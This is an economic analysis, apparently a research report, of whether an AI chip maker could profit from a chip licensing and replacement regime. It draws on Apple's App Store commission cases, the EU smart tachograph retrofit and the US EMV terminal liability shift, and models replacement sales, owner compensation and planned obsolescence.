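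Apple points to a study it funded, in which lower commissions in the EU had little effect on app prices, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denied permission to appeal loss in $1B+ developer lawsuit*. Apple's funding is a reason for caution, but the result is plausible for games and other apps that cost almost nothing to supply to another user. If the result is right, it would mean that developers had been bearing the commission. The study therefore helps Apple against the users Kent represents but hurts it against developers, who are claiming £785 million. In June 2026 the tribunal refused to throw out the developers' claim and said it might be "unusually strong", as Law360's *Apple Loses Bid To Decertify £785M App Store Class Action* reports. Google paid £260 million to settle a similar case with developers, and the tribunal approved the deal in September, according to Law360's *Google Wins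 Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*.

AI model providers are somewhere between the games and the music services. Serving customers takes only a small part of Anthropic's revenue, so on the tribunal's reasoning it would bear a good part of a commission at first. This would probably change over a few years, because providers also have to recover the cost of training new models. If a fee prevented that, some would raise prices and others would spend less on research.

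### Whether security required the fee

Apple's defence has three parts. Central control protects users from fraud and malicious software, reviewing apps costs money, and developers use Apple's intellectual property.

There is evidence that customers value Apple's security. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, uses an iPhone and admitted at the trial that he thought Apple's approach to privacy was better than Google's. But when Apple argued that its control over payments protected customers from fraud, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the data "far from clear". Apple's simple refund rules had in some cases helped people cheat developers.

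The UK tribunal rejected the security defence altogether, finding that Apple's restrictions were neither necessary for the benefits Apple claimed nor proportionate to them. According to Hausfeld, which represented the winning side and so is not a neutral source, the tribunal also thought competition was more likely to deliver those benefits.

Apple's European terms show how security checks can be separated from the commission. Apple still checks every app for basic functions and serious threats, including apps that customers download from a developer's own website, and charges 5 per cent on sales of those apps. Apple says that this check is more limited than its App Store review and that a dishonest developer selling through a website could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. That is a reasonable argument for stronger checks, but it does little to justify a higher percentage,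 since an app that earns $100 million is not a thousand times harder to inspect than one that earns $100,000.

The cost of review is also a poor explanation for the fee, because Apple's total spending on the store was about a quarter of the commission. Intellectual property is a better explanation. According to MacRumors, Apple sought compensation for its technology in the December 2025 appeal, and the court accepted that it could charge something. The British tribunal gave the argument less weight. Apple said that without the commission it would have charged all developers, including those with free apps, for its tools, but the tribunal found no evidence for this.

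Epic, which has spent six years in court with Apple, also charges for its technology. Developers who use its Unreal Engine, software for building three-dimensional games, typically pay 5 per cent of gross revenue, and since 2020 they have paid only after a product has earned $1 million. Apple has set the same rate for the use of its technology alone. Developers can choose another engine, so Epic's rate is closer to a market price than Apple's.

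A 5 per cent commission on all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $1.35 billion, or 1.3 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A commission on only the revenue earned on Nvidia's chips would have been $0.8–0.9 billion. Nvidia could argue that its programming software, CUDA, justifies such a fee, but it already recovers the cost of that software through the price of its chips, as Apple arguably does for its own software through the price of the iPhone.

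### What a chip maker could copy

Apple had to defend its App Store restrictions as a business choice, and in Britain it failed. If a law required AI chips to check for approval, Nvidia would not have to show that the check was necessary, because the legislature would already have decided that. Nvidia's fee could still be challenged. The British tribunal treated Apple's excessive commission as a separate offence from its restrictions, so lawful restrictions would not have protected the commission. American antitrust law does not generally forbid high prices, so Nvidia would have more freedom to set its fee there, unless the licensing law capped the fee or gave it to the regulator.

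Nvidia would in some ways have a weaker case than Apple did in the United States. The judge found that Apple had no power over the smartphone market, where it had 15 per cent of global sales in 2020. Nvidia's share of AI computing capacity is more than four times as large. Epic also failed to show that people were unaware of Apple's restrictions when they bought their iPhones, and the judge found no "bait-and-switch". Chip owners would find it much easier to prove they were unaware of a licence check if a firmware update added it after they bought the chip.

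The two markets differ most in bargaining power. The App Store has about two million apps, and a developer that wants to reach iPhone owners has traditionally had nowhere else to go. When Epic challenged Apple in 2020, Apple removed Fortnite, even though Epic was worth billions of dollars and Fortnite was one of the most popular games in the world. But people use AI models over the internet and can't tell which chip produced an answer, so Anthropic can move its work from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs without losing customers. Apple could also give most developers a 15 per cent rate and still collect more from the largest games. For a chip maker, the few providers large enough to demand a discount would make up nearly the whole market.

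A chip maker might still find Apple's record encouraging, because the courts have been slow. iPhone users first sued over the commission in 2011. Apple still collects most of it, and its highest standard rate in the EU is only four percentage points lower than in 2008. Nvidia could earn a great deal from a commission in 15 years, even if it eventually lost in court. It would have less time than Apple, though, because its customers can already buy other chips.

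## Truck tachographs and payment terminals, replaced by order

The other half of the 2025 forum plan is to sell a new chip to every owner of an old one. Truck tachographs and payment terminals are better tests of this than Nintendo's or Apple's products, because neither company made owners replace a working device. An EU law made hauliers replace the tachographs, or driving recorders, in trucks that cross borders. In the United States, Visa and Mastercard let shops keep old payment terminals but made those that did bear the cost of some fraud. Both devices contain security hardware that an outside body must certify.

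### New recorders for trucks that cross borders

A tachograph records a truck driver's time at the wheel so that inspectors can enforce limits on driving time. Drivers and employers sometimes have reason to falsify the record, so a national authority must approve each model. The Swedish Transport Agency's *Approval Certificate for Smart Tachographs* (2026) shows that an authority can also withdraw approval. Few companies make tachographs. The main ones during the latest changeover were Continental, under the VDO brand, the American company Stoneridge, and Intellic.

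New trucks have needed the current model, smart tachograph version 2, since 21 August 2023. The EU also ordered owners to retrofit older vehicles used outside the country of registration.

| Vehicles | Deadline for version 2 | What happened to the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New trucks registered 21 August to 31 December 2023 | Registration | Countries could allow until 18 August 2025 |
| Cross-border trucks with an analogue or early digital device | 31 December 2024 | Two months' grace |
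| Cross-border trucks with smart version 1 | 18 August 2025 | Held |

The rules extended to vans of more than 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders for hire on 1 July 2026, according to Ireland's Road Safety Authority. A truck that never left its own country could keep its old tachograph. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *New requirements applying to tachographs* also ties the replacement to international transport. A haulier with a mixed fleet could therefore avoid some of the cost by moving its oldest trucks to domestic routes.

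In its March 2024 note *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2 in vehicles operating in a Member State*, the European Commission estimated that several hundred thousand vehicles needed a new device by the end of 2024 and several hundred thousand more by August 2025. Workshops must inspect every tachograph at least once every two years. Owners of the oldest devices had 16 months to replace them, so about two-thirds would have an inspection due in that time. Owners of version 1 devices had the full two years. The Commission calculated that close to 80 per cent of all the vehicles could get the new device at a routine inspection, without an extra trip to a workshop.

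Many owners waited anyway. In March 2024 the European Commission warned that hauliers were not using their inspections to replace their tachographs, and that late orders would cause a spike in demand. *Member States reach consensus on grace period for tachograph retrofitting* (2024), from the hauliers' association IRU, reports that in December a significant number of operators were still not ready to continue cross-border work on 1 January. The Commission's *Summary Report* (2025) of the meeting that granted the two extra months describes the extension as an "educational learning period".

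The earlier extension, by contrast, was granted because makers could not supply enough devices in the second half of 2023. Trans.INFO quotes an IRU official as saying that without it, many new trucks would have been in difficulty. Industry met the final deadline in August 2025, after supply problems, workshop delays and technical glitches described in DevelopmentAid's *EU trucking companies meet smart tachograph deadline after delays*.

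Hauliers paid for the devices, the fitting and the time their trucks spent off the road. If the device and fitting cost an illustrative €1,000 per vehicle, and each of the two deadlines covered 400,000 vehicles, hauliers would have paid €800 million for devices and fitting. Makers would have shared that money with dealers and workshops.

### What one tachograph maker earned

Stoneridge gives the clearest view of a tachograph maker's sales. In its *SRI Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, it reported just under $60 million of revenue from the new tachograph in 2024, almost double the year before. That was about 7 per cent of its total sales. The increase of roughly $30 million did not make up for lower sales elsewhere, and the total fell from $976 million to $908 million, according to EdgarTools' *Stoneridge Inc*.

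The near-doubling also overstates the effect of the retrofit order. The device became compulsory in new trucks only in late August 2023, so 2023 had four months of full demand, when supply was short. The 2024 figure combines sales for existing trucks with sales to truck makers, which must fit a tachograph in every new truck whether or not older trucks need replacements. Some of the growth must also have replaced sales of Stoneridge's earlier models.

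What happened afterwards is just as hard to measure. Stoneridge reported that sales in its electronics division, which makes the tachograph, fell 10.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, the first full quarter after the final truck deadline. The drop was about $16 million, close to what the tachograph earned in an average quarter of 2024. Stoneridge attributed it mainly to lower truck production in Europe and North America. The end of the retrofits may have contributed, but lower production alone could explain the drop, and it also reduces the number of tachographs needed for new trucks. Earlier in 2025 the company had won a new contract to supply the device to a truck maker, so its tachograph business did not end with the deadline.

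There is little sign that Stoneridge used the deadline to raise prices. Its gross margin was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, although a product with 7 per cent of sales could become much more profitable without changing the total much. The electronics division had an adjusted operating margin of 3.5 per cent in the quarter of the first retrofit deadline, and 0.2 per cent a year later. Stoneridge (2025) lists customers' demands for price cuts among its risks. Truck makers can bargain because they buy in bulk, but a haulier with five trucks and a December deadline can't.

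Most of the retrofit sales were probably additional. A tachograph normally stays in its truck for the life of the vehicle, and the next truck comes with its own, so an owner who replaces the device midway buys an extra one and buys no fewer later. The exceptions are devices that were about to fail and trucks that would soon have been scrapped. Each truck needs the retrofit only once, but the EU can create another round of sales by requiring a new version. It made smart version 1 compulsory in new trucks in June 2019 and version 2 only four years later, so a truck bought in 2020 for international work needed a second tachograph by the age of five.

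### Moving the cost of card fraud to shops

American shops took card payments by magnetic stripe long after most other countries had switched to chips. Criminals can easily copy a stripe, but a chip produces a different code for each payment. The chip standard, EMV, is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which adopted it in 1994.

When a criminal paid in a shop with a counterfeit card, the bank that had issued the real one usually bore the loss. From October 2015, the card networks' rules moved the loss to the shop's side if the card had a chip and the terminal could not read it. This change, known as the liability shift, was a term in private contracts, and old terminals went on working.

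Each shop could therefore compare the price of a terminal with the fraud it expected. Suppose a terminal costs $300 and lasts five years, or $60 a year. A café that loses less than $60 a year to counterfeit cards is better off waiting, while an electronics shop that loses one $800 laptop has lost more than two terminals cost. The incentive was strongest for large retailers selling expensive goods, and they upgraded first.

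Terminals also face a slower deadline, because their security approvals expire. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, approves each model against a numbered version of its security standard. Expiry mainly stops the sale of new units, and shops can generally keep using their existing ones for some time. This pushes makers to keep redesigning their products without forcing every owner to buy at once. Ingenico, a French company and one of the two largest makers, announced the first approval under version 5 in November 2016. An early approval gives a maker more years to sell the model.

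### The surge and the slump

Verifone, Ingenico's American competitor, reported that its North American revenue rose 50 per cent, from $526 million in the year to October 2014 to $792 million in the following year. Quarterly revenue there peaked in the quarter after the liability shift and then fell for more than a year. The table combines Verifone's filings with figures from Digital Transactions' *VeriFone Looks to the Future* and *VeriFone's Galant Says Networks' EMV Extension for Fuel Pumps Will Hurt*, and compares each quarter with the quarterly average for the year to October 2014, $132 million.

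| Quarter ending | Verifone's North American revenue | Compared with the 2014 average |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | $149m | +13% |
| July 2015 | $209m | +59% |
| October 2015 (liability shift) | $230m | +75% |
| January 2016 | $236m | +79% |
| April 2016 | $209m | +59% |
| July 2016 | $196m | +49% |
| October 2016 | $171m | +30% |
| January 2017 | $166m | +26% |
| April 2017 | $157m | +20% |
| January 2018 | $124m | −6% |

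Ingenico had a shorter, sharper fall. It told shareholders that the American change to chip cards had made the United States its leading market in 2015. Its *Registration Document 2016* puts North American revenue for 2016 at €276 million, down 13 per cent, and for the fourth quarter at €66 million, down 32 per cent. These figures imply a fall of only about 5 per cent in the first nine months. According to its *Registration Document 2017*, North America brought in about 10 per cent of Ingenico's €2.5 billion revenue in 2017, or some €250 million.

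Neither company predicted the slump. In December 2015 Verifone forecast that its North American revenue would grow by 5 per cent in the next year, but it grew by less than 3 per cent, to about $812 million. Digital Transactions reports that in June 2016 the company announced record quarterly revenue and cut its forecast for the year on the same day. Its shares fell by as much as 20 per cent on one day in September. Fortune (2016) explains that investors had expected shops to replace their terminals in large numbers.

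### Why sales fell

Verifone gave two main reasons in its filing for the quarter to April 2017: many customers had already upgraded the year before, and the card networks had postponed the deadline for fuel pumps. One would expect the first after any deadline. The second was a change in the rule, like the other concessions the networks made in 2016.

Many shops had complained about the fraud losses that the new rules passed to them. Visa responded by exempting them from liability for payments under $25 until April 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *EMV Hurdles Hurt U.S. Sales for Major Terminal Makers*. That removed much of the pressure on cafés and other small shops. In December the networks moved the fuel-pump deadline from October 2017 to October 2020. Paul Galant, Verifone's chief executive, said the company was "disappointed and somewhat shocked at the three-year delay".

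Ingenico's *Trading Update* attributes the American decline to the relaxed rules alone, an explanation that a company has reason to prefer if it has overestimated its market. But PYMNTS quotes Galant as saying in September 2016 that large retailers were postponing orders while they adapted their software and had it certified, and that distributors were not clearing their stock. In early 2017 the companies that supply terminals to small shops still held three to four months of stock. Some of the terminals sold during the surge had therefore gone into warehouses, and shops had to use up that stock before Verifone could sell more.

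The best evidence that the postponement mattered comes from the quarter to January 2018. North American revenue fell 25 per cent from the year before, mainly because of fuel retailers, while sales to small and medium-sized shops grew by more than 20 per cent, according to Digital Transactions. Those sales would not have grown if the whole market had been saturated. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the 2016 fall came from each cause.

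### Added sales and pull-forward

In the simplest case, a replacement deadline doesn't increase total sales. Suppose that shops own six million terminals that each last six years, so makers normally sell a million a year. If a rule makes shops replace every terminal in the first year, makers sell six million that year and none for the next five, which is the same six-year total. They are paid earlier, but they have to build factories for the peak or turn customers away, and then get through five years without sales.

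Verifone's sales did not follow this pattern closely. Over the ten quarters from November 2014 to April 2017, its North American revenue was about $610 million higher than it would have been at the 2014 quarterly average. If all of that had come from customers buying early, later sales should have fallen short by a similar amount. But the shortfall in the quarter to January 2018 was only about $8 million, and at that rate it would have taken almost 20 years to offset the increase.

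A good part of the surge was therefore probably additional sales. Some shops had magnetic-stripe terminals that might have worked for many more years, and some of the remaining demand came from shops that had never taken cards. Galant estimated in early 2017, well over a year after the liability shift, that there were still five million devices to sell.

The estimate is uncertain, though. North American revenue includes services, which held up better than terminal sales, and could include revenue from companies that Verifone bought. The 2014 average already contained some early chip purchases, which makes the surge look smaller than it was. Many of the terminals that shops replaced in 2015 would not have worn out until 2019 or later. Verifone's new owners took the company private in 2018, so its public accounts end before the resulting gap in sales would have appeared.

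A replacement order seems to add more sales the longer owners would otherwise have kept the old device. A tachograph would have stayed in its truck until the truck was scrapped, so nearly all the forced sales were extra. Shops replace payment terminals from time to time anyway, so each forced sale partly displaced a later one. AI chips are closer to terminals, because owners also replace them every few years.

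When the Indian government withdrew most banknotes from circulation in November 2016, many shops needed a way to take cards for the first time. Verifone's revenue in Asia-Pacific rose from $103 million to $139 million in the six months to April 2017, mainly for this reason. These shops had no old terminals to replace, so far less of the gain came from sales pulled forward from later years, though some of the shops would have started taking cards later anyway.

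### What the surge did to profits and prices

Shops paid for the American terminals, either directly or through their payment processors. The banks that issued the cards gained because they no longer bore the fraud losses at shops without chip readers. Visa and Mastercard wrote the rule but earned nothing from terminal sales, so they lost little by relaxing it when shops complained.

There is no clear evidence that Verifone raised the price of a given terminal during the rush. Its gross margin on terminals and related systems rose from 37 per cent in the year to October 2014 to 41 per cent in the next, then fell from 42 to 38 per cent between the first halves of its 2016 and 2017 financial years. Verifone attributes the later fall mainly to the mix of products and countries, since North American sales generally earn higher margins, and the 2015 rise could have the same cause.

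The evidence that prices fell afterwards is a little better. In June 2016 Fortune reported that weaker demand had increased competition and forced Verifone to consider cutting prices. However, Verifone's 2017 filing mentions competitive pricing in Latin America and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but not in North America, so the American slump may have had little to do with any fall in prices.

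In the six months to April 2017, revenue from Verifone's systems business fell 19 per cent from a year earlier, to $551 million, while that business's operating income fell 45 per cent, to $88 million. Each dollar of lost sales reduced operating income by about 55 cents, because research, staff and offices cost nearly as much in a bad year as in a good one. The company as a whole made a net loss of $107 million, largely because it left its fuel-pump advertising business and wrote down its taxi business, and only partly because of the terminal slump.

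A surge can also be expensive to serve. Verifone warns in its filing that when orders crowd into the end of a quarter, it may run short of components and pay more for labour and delivery. If it stocks up in advance, it may be left with obsolete products. Ingenico was better placed, because outside contractors made nearly all its terminals and it could raise or lower production with demand. Its revenue elsewhere also grew in 2016, by 14 per cent in Europe and Africa and 25 per cent in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, so its total revenue still rose 8 per cent at constant exchange rates.

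### Fewer suppliers, but not because of the deadline

By 2016 the payment terminal market had two main makers. Ingenico estimated its own share at about 40 per cent of the terminals delivered that year. The company traces the concentration to five deals:

- Verifone bought Lipman in 2006.
- Ingenico merged with Sagem Monétel in March 2008.
- Hypercom bought the terminal business of Thales in April 2008.
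- Verifone bought Gemalto's terminal business in 2010.
- Verifone bought most of Hypercom in 2011.

All five came at least four years before the American liability shift, so the shift cannot have caused them. Certification may have helped more generally. Ingenico describes it as a high barrier to entry, since a terminal has to meet global security standards, obtain separate approvals for the applications used in each country and satisfy individual banks' requirements. A company that already has 2,500 approved applications can spread the cost of certification over far more sales than a newcomer can. But Ingenico was writing for its shareholders, so it had a reason to emphasize the barrier.

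Some companies still got past the barrier. Ingenico names the Chinese maker Pax as a competitor and acknowledges that Square and similar companies had entered the market with card readers that work with a phone or tablet. Square and its peers sold to market traders, tradespeople and other very small businesses that the large makers had mostly neglected. Ingenico complained that some of these readers did not meet every security requirement, and began selling its own.

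The tachograph market is a poorer test because it had only a handful of makers before the retrofit. The order gave those makers several hundred thousand extra customers at each deadline, and a newcomer would have needed an approved device in time to serve them. Stoneridge already had an approved device, but the new model brought in less than a tenth of its revenue in the year of the first deadline.

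## What a replacement deadline would add to AI chip sales

As with payment terminals, the gain from a deadline for AI chips would depend on how long owners would otherwise keep them. It would also depend on whether the makers could supply the replacements.

### How long owners keep their chips

Nvidia releases a new chip design roughly every year, but owners rarely throw out their old chips. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes a "value cascade". A chip first trains large models, then runs finished models for users, and ends up doing general scientific and business computing, perhaps for a new owner.

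Company accounts spread the cost of a chip over its useful life, the period for which the owner expects to use it, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Hyperscalers used to assume that servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Depreciation on a $25,000 chip is $6,250 a year over four years but $4,167 over six, so assuming a longer life raises reported profit. Meta said that longer lives added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

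Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the new useful lives are too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies disagree about how long their equipment will last. In early 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

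Cooper does not think this shows that either company is wrong, because a useful life depends on the owner's plans. A company that sells its chips after three years should also deduct their expected resale value from the cost, which reduces the yearly charge. He adds that a company that assumes too long a life eventually has to report a loss, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early. Such losses are a check on the estimates, but they come years after the higher profits.

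Rents for older AI chips rose in 2026 after falling. At the end of 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of over $8, and the older A100 rented for $1.35. Princeton CITP concluded at the time that renters were paying little more than the running costs. By October 2026, H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January and rents for the H200, a later version, had risen 160 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Every model in that data rented for 9 to 143 per cent more than it would have if its value had fallen in a straight line over six years.

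Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched them. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave have a strong interest in showing that old chips hold their value, but a survey of more than 100 market participants also found that they do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before.

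The evidence makes it likely that owners in late 2026 would have kept most of their old chips for several more years. But high rents during a shortage don't prove that chips will last six years in normal times. Rajgopal (2026), *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts.

Some owners also keep old chips because their buildings lack the power and cooling for newer ones. Many older data centres can supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, enough for a few A100 servers at 6.5 kilowatts each. Nvidia's current racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. An owner who had to replace A100s with these racks would have to rebuild the power supply and cooling or move to another site, so replacement would cost much more than the chips alone.

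### How much of the stock is old

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity multiplies by *g* every year and owners never retire a chip. If capacity is now *S*, it was *S/g²* two years ago, so chips more than two years old make up 1/*g²* of the total. Over the next year, makers will add (*g* − 1)*S*. Replacing the old chips with the same amount of new capacity would require 1/(*g²*(*g* − 1)) times that year's additions, and replacing every chip would require 1/(*g* − 1) times.

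Epoch AI estimated that capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1. At 3.3-fold growth, chips over two years old make up about 9 per cent of capacity, and replacing them would take capacity equal to 4 per cent of the next year's additions. Across the range of growth rates, that figure is 2 to 8 per cent. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

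| Growth in capacity per year | Chips over two years old, share of capacity | Replacing them, share of next year's additions | Replacing every chip, share of next year's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (all makers, 2022–2025) | 9% | 4% | 43% |
| 2.5-fold (all makers, since 2024) | 16% | 11% | 67% |
| 2.3-fold (Nvidia's chips, since 2019) | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| 2-fold | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 1.5-fold | 44% | 89% | 200% |

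The percentages rise as growth slows because old chips make up more of the stock and replacement sales are compared with fewer new sales. The 2025 forum plan's claim that replacement would double Nvidia's business would be true for one year if capacity doubled each year and the rule required every chip to be scrapped, including those bought the month before.

The formula doesn't subtract chips that owners have already thrown away, so it slightly overstates the old stock. It also assumes that owners replace their computing capacity rather than buy one new chip for each old one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in leading systems improved 1.6-fold a year, so an owner could replace 100 three-year-old chips with about 24 new ones.

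Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates imply that chips over two years old made up 6 per cent of all those sold by September 2025, or about 1.0 million of 16.5 million H100-equivalents, counting sales from the start of 2022. The share is below the formula's 9 per cent because capacity grew about fourfold a year over the two years to September 2025. Chips sold by September 2024 add up to 5.0 million. If the total stock grew 2.6-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, the rate in a November headline from Epoch AI, it reached about 43 million, and chips over two years old were about 12 per cent of it.

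About 3.45 million of those 5.0 million H100-equivalents were Nvidia's. A B300, which by its specifications equals about 2.5 H100s, sold for around $43,000 in 2025, or $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Replacing all of Nvidia's old capacity with B300s would bring in about $59 billion, less than two months of data-centre revenue at the October 2026 rate. The gross profit would be about $44 billion, more than a 30 per cent commission on Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest revenue would bring in over a year.

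But some of these sales would have happened later anyway. Suppose an owner normally replaces a chip after six years and the rule forces a replacement after three. All the owner's later purchases also move forward by three years, which is half a cycle, so over a long period the maker gains half a sale. The H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold by September 2024 were on average about 2.6 years old two years later. With a six-year life, forcing their owners to replace them then would add a little over half a sale per chip, so perhaps $33 billion of the $59 billion would be additional.

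Advance notice would quickly reduce replacement sales. If every chip sold after the announcement could check approvals and capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, chips without that ability would make up 40 per cent of capacity after one year, 16 per cent after two, 6 per cent after three and less than 3 per cent after four. A chip maker that wanted replacement sales would therefore lobby for a short deadline, but a regulator would choose a long one if it wanted owners to cooperate.

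### When the makers are sold out

Nvidia would also have to make the extra chips, and in November 2026 demand already far exceeded supply. According to NDTV Profit, the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter and growth of about 75 per cent in the financial year after that, even without a replacement order. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to limited supplies of memory chips and limited capacity on TSMC's advanced production lines, and a licensing law would not expand either. Each replacement chip would therefore be one that another customer could not buy, and Nvidia would sell about the same number.

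Nvidia could still raise its prices. Suppose 16 per cent of capacity stops working on the deadline, capacity otherwise grows 2.5-fold a year, and rents rise by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of capacity lost. Rents would jump by 19 per cent, but the increase would shrink to 7 per cent after one year and 3 per cent after two as new chips arrived. A chip bought at the deadline and used for five years would earn about 4 per cent more than without the rule. If Nvidia raised its prices by the full 4 per cent, it would gain about $4 billion on a quarter's data-centre sales, and less in each later quarter.

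The true gain could be larger, because customers may not cut back much when prices rise. SemiAnalysis argues that users of AI tools get back five to ten times what they spend, so rents could rise a lot before demand fell. If rents rose by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent of capacity lost, Nvidia's gain would roughly double. Owners of newer chips would also gain, since they could charge the higher rents without buying anything. AI companies that rent their computing would pay for all of these gains.

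A deadline would add more sales in a slump, when Nvidia would have spare production capacity and no queue of other customers. Owners would also object less, because their old chips would be earning little. Nvidia would want a replacement order most in a slump, but it was far from one in late 2026.

If regulators accepted a firmware update, these gains would shrink to whatever came from replacing the chips that could not take it.

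### Paying owners for chips that still work

The forum plan offers owners some money for their old GPUs but doesn't specify how much or who would pay. Rajgopal's accounting article distinguishes several ways to value a chip, and the choice would matter a great deal to the owners. Book value is the original cost minus depreciation so far. Exit value is the price a buyer would pay today. Value in use is what the chip will still earn for its present owner.

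An H100 bought for $25,000 three years ago has a book value of $12,500 if its owner assumes a six-year life. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, it brings in about $20,600 a year, or about $11,800 after electricity, staff and the building if these cost $1.00 an hour. Even if the rent fell by 35 cents an hour in each of the next two years, the chip would earn about $26,000 after those costs over its last three years, more than it cost new. An owner who received only book value would lose about half of what the chip was worth.

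There is a little evidence on resale value from China. In September 2026 a seller asked 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. That is 40 months' rent at 85,000 yuan a month, the highest rent for the same model. SMM warns that a single asking price is not enough to represent the market, but no seller would ask that much for a machine that buyers expected to scrap in a year.

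Nvidia would lose about $4 billion if it paid owners book value for their H100s and H200s when replacing them with B300s. It had sold about 2.9 million of the older chips by September 2024, for about $73 billion at Epoch AI's average price. Depreciated over six years, they had a book value of about $41 billion two years later. Replacing them would bring in about $50 billion, of which about $37 billion would be gross profit. The loss would be larger if the estimate left out replacements that owners would have bought later anyway.

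If taxpayers paid instead, the replacement scheme would become a public subsidy to the chip maker. If nobody compensated the owners, the hyperscalers would bear most of the cost, because they own 71 per cent of capacity. They would also have to report it sooner, because a deadline shortens the chips' useful life in the accounts. The owner of the three-year-old H100 would normally record $4,167 of depreciation a year, but with one year's notice it would have to record the remaining $12,500 in that year. American owners would probably sue, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The outcome is hard to predict, because courts have often let governments ban dangerous goods without paying.

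The cost of scrapping chips could also grow over time. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh argues that better AI models make existing chips more valuable, because the same hardware does more valuable work. He calculates that if one H100-equivalent could run a model as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current wages, 15 times the rent when he wrote. He accepts that an engineer's value would probably fall if there were millions more engineers. But he seems right that better models make chips more valuable, so a law passed several years from now could destroy more value per chip than one passed today.

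### Old chips as competition for new ones

A deadline could also help a chip maker by removing competition from chips it has already sold. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a monopolist selling a durable product has this problem. After selling to the buyers who will pay the most, it has a reason to cut the price and sell to everyone else. Buyers expect the cut, so some wait, and the monopolist can't charge as much to begin with. It can avoid this by renting the product out or making it wear out sooner. In the 1980s Jeremy Bulow built formal models of the problem, including one of planned obsolescence, which means deliberately making products short-lived.

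In an invented two-year example, each chip costs Nvidia $2,000 to make and lasts both years. Users will run 10 − *R* million chips in a year when the yearly rent is *R* thousand dollars. Nvidia's best plan is to sell 4 million chips in the first year at $10,000 each and another 2 million in the second year at $4,000. The first-year price is the sum of the two years' rents, $6,000 and $4,000. Nvidia earns a profit of $32 billion in the first year and $4 billion in the second, or $36 billion in total.

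Now suppose an unexpected rule makes every existing chip unusable at the end of the first year. With no old chips to compete with, Nvidia sells 4 million in the second year at $6,000 each, making a profit of $16 billion. Its total profit rises from $36 billion to $48 billion. The owners of the first 4 million chips lose $4,000 on each, or $16 billion in total. That is more than the $12 billion Nvidia gains, so Nvidia could not compensate them and still come out ahead.

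If buyers know about the rule from the start, it lowers Nvidia's earnings instead of raising them. A chip that works for one year is worth only $6,000 to buyers, so Nvidia earns $16 billion each year, or $32 billion in total. This is $4 billion less than with no rule, because Nvidia has to make 8 million chips instead of 6 million and buyers pay only for the time they get.

| | Profit, year 1 | Profit, year 2 | Total |
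|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $32bn | $4bn | $36bn |
| Rule that nobody expected | $32bn | $16bn | $48bn |
| Rule that buyers expected | $16bn | $16bn | $32bn |

If chips cost nothing to make, the expected rule would raise Nvidia's profit too, from $45 billion to $50 billion. But with the example's 80 per cent margin at the first-year price, close to Nvidia's 75 per cent, the expected rule lowers profit. A maker would therefore gain mainly from the first, unexpected deadline. After that, buyers would allow for another.

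The example also exaggerates how much old chips compete with new ones. Without the rule, two-thirds of the chips in use in its second year are old. In the real market, chips over two years old are only about 12 to 16 per cent of capacity, because total capacity grows so fast. Princeton CITP says the pressure runs mostly the other way, with each new generation lowering the price of the last. It compares this with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25 to 30 per cent of their value a year. Nvidia is also not the only seller, and Bulow found that a firm facing possible new competitors has less reason to shorten the life of its products.

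Under Coase's other solution, renting, a maker would have no reason to scrap chips early. Google rents out its TPUs and loses the income if an old one stops working. Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds give it some of the same incentive. The two halves of the forum plan therefore partly conflict, since a maker that takes a share of what old chips earn loses that share when a deadline switches them off.

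### A yearly fee on each chip

A licensing regime could speed up replacement without a deadline by charging a yearly fee for each chip. Suppose an old chip costs $3,000 a year to run, and a new one costs $13,000 a year, including its purchase price, but does four times the work. Without a fee, four old chips do the same work as one new chip for $1,000 less a year, so the owner keeps them. A yearly fee of *F* per chip adds 4*F* to the cost of the old chips and *F* to the cost of the new one, so replacement becomes cheaper once 3*F* is more than $1,000, or *F* is above about $333.

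The result is sensitive to how much better the new chip is.

| Work done by a new chip, compared with an old one | Yearly fee above which replacement is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 2 times | $7,000 |
| 2.5 times | $3,667 |
| 3 times | $2,000 |
| 4 times | $333 |
| 5 times | No fee needed |

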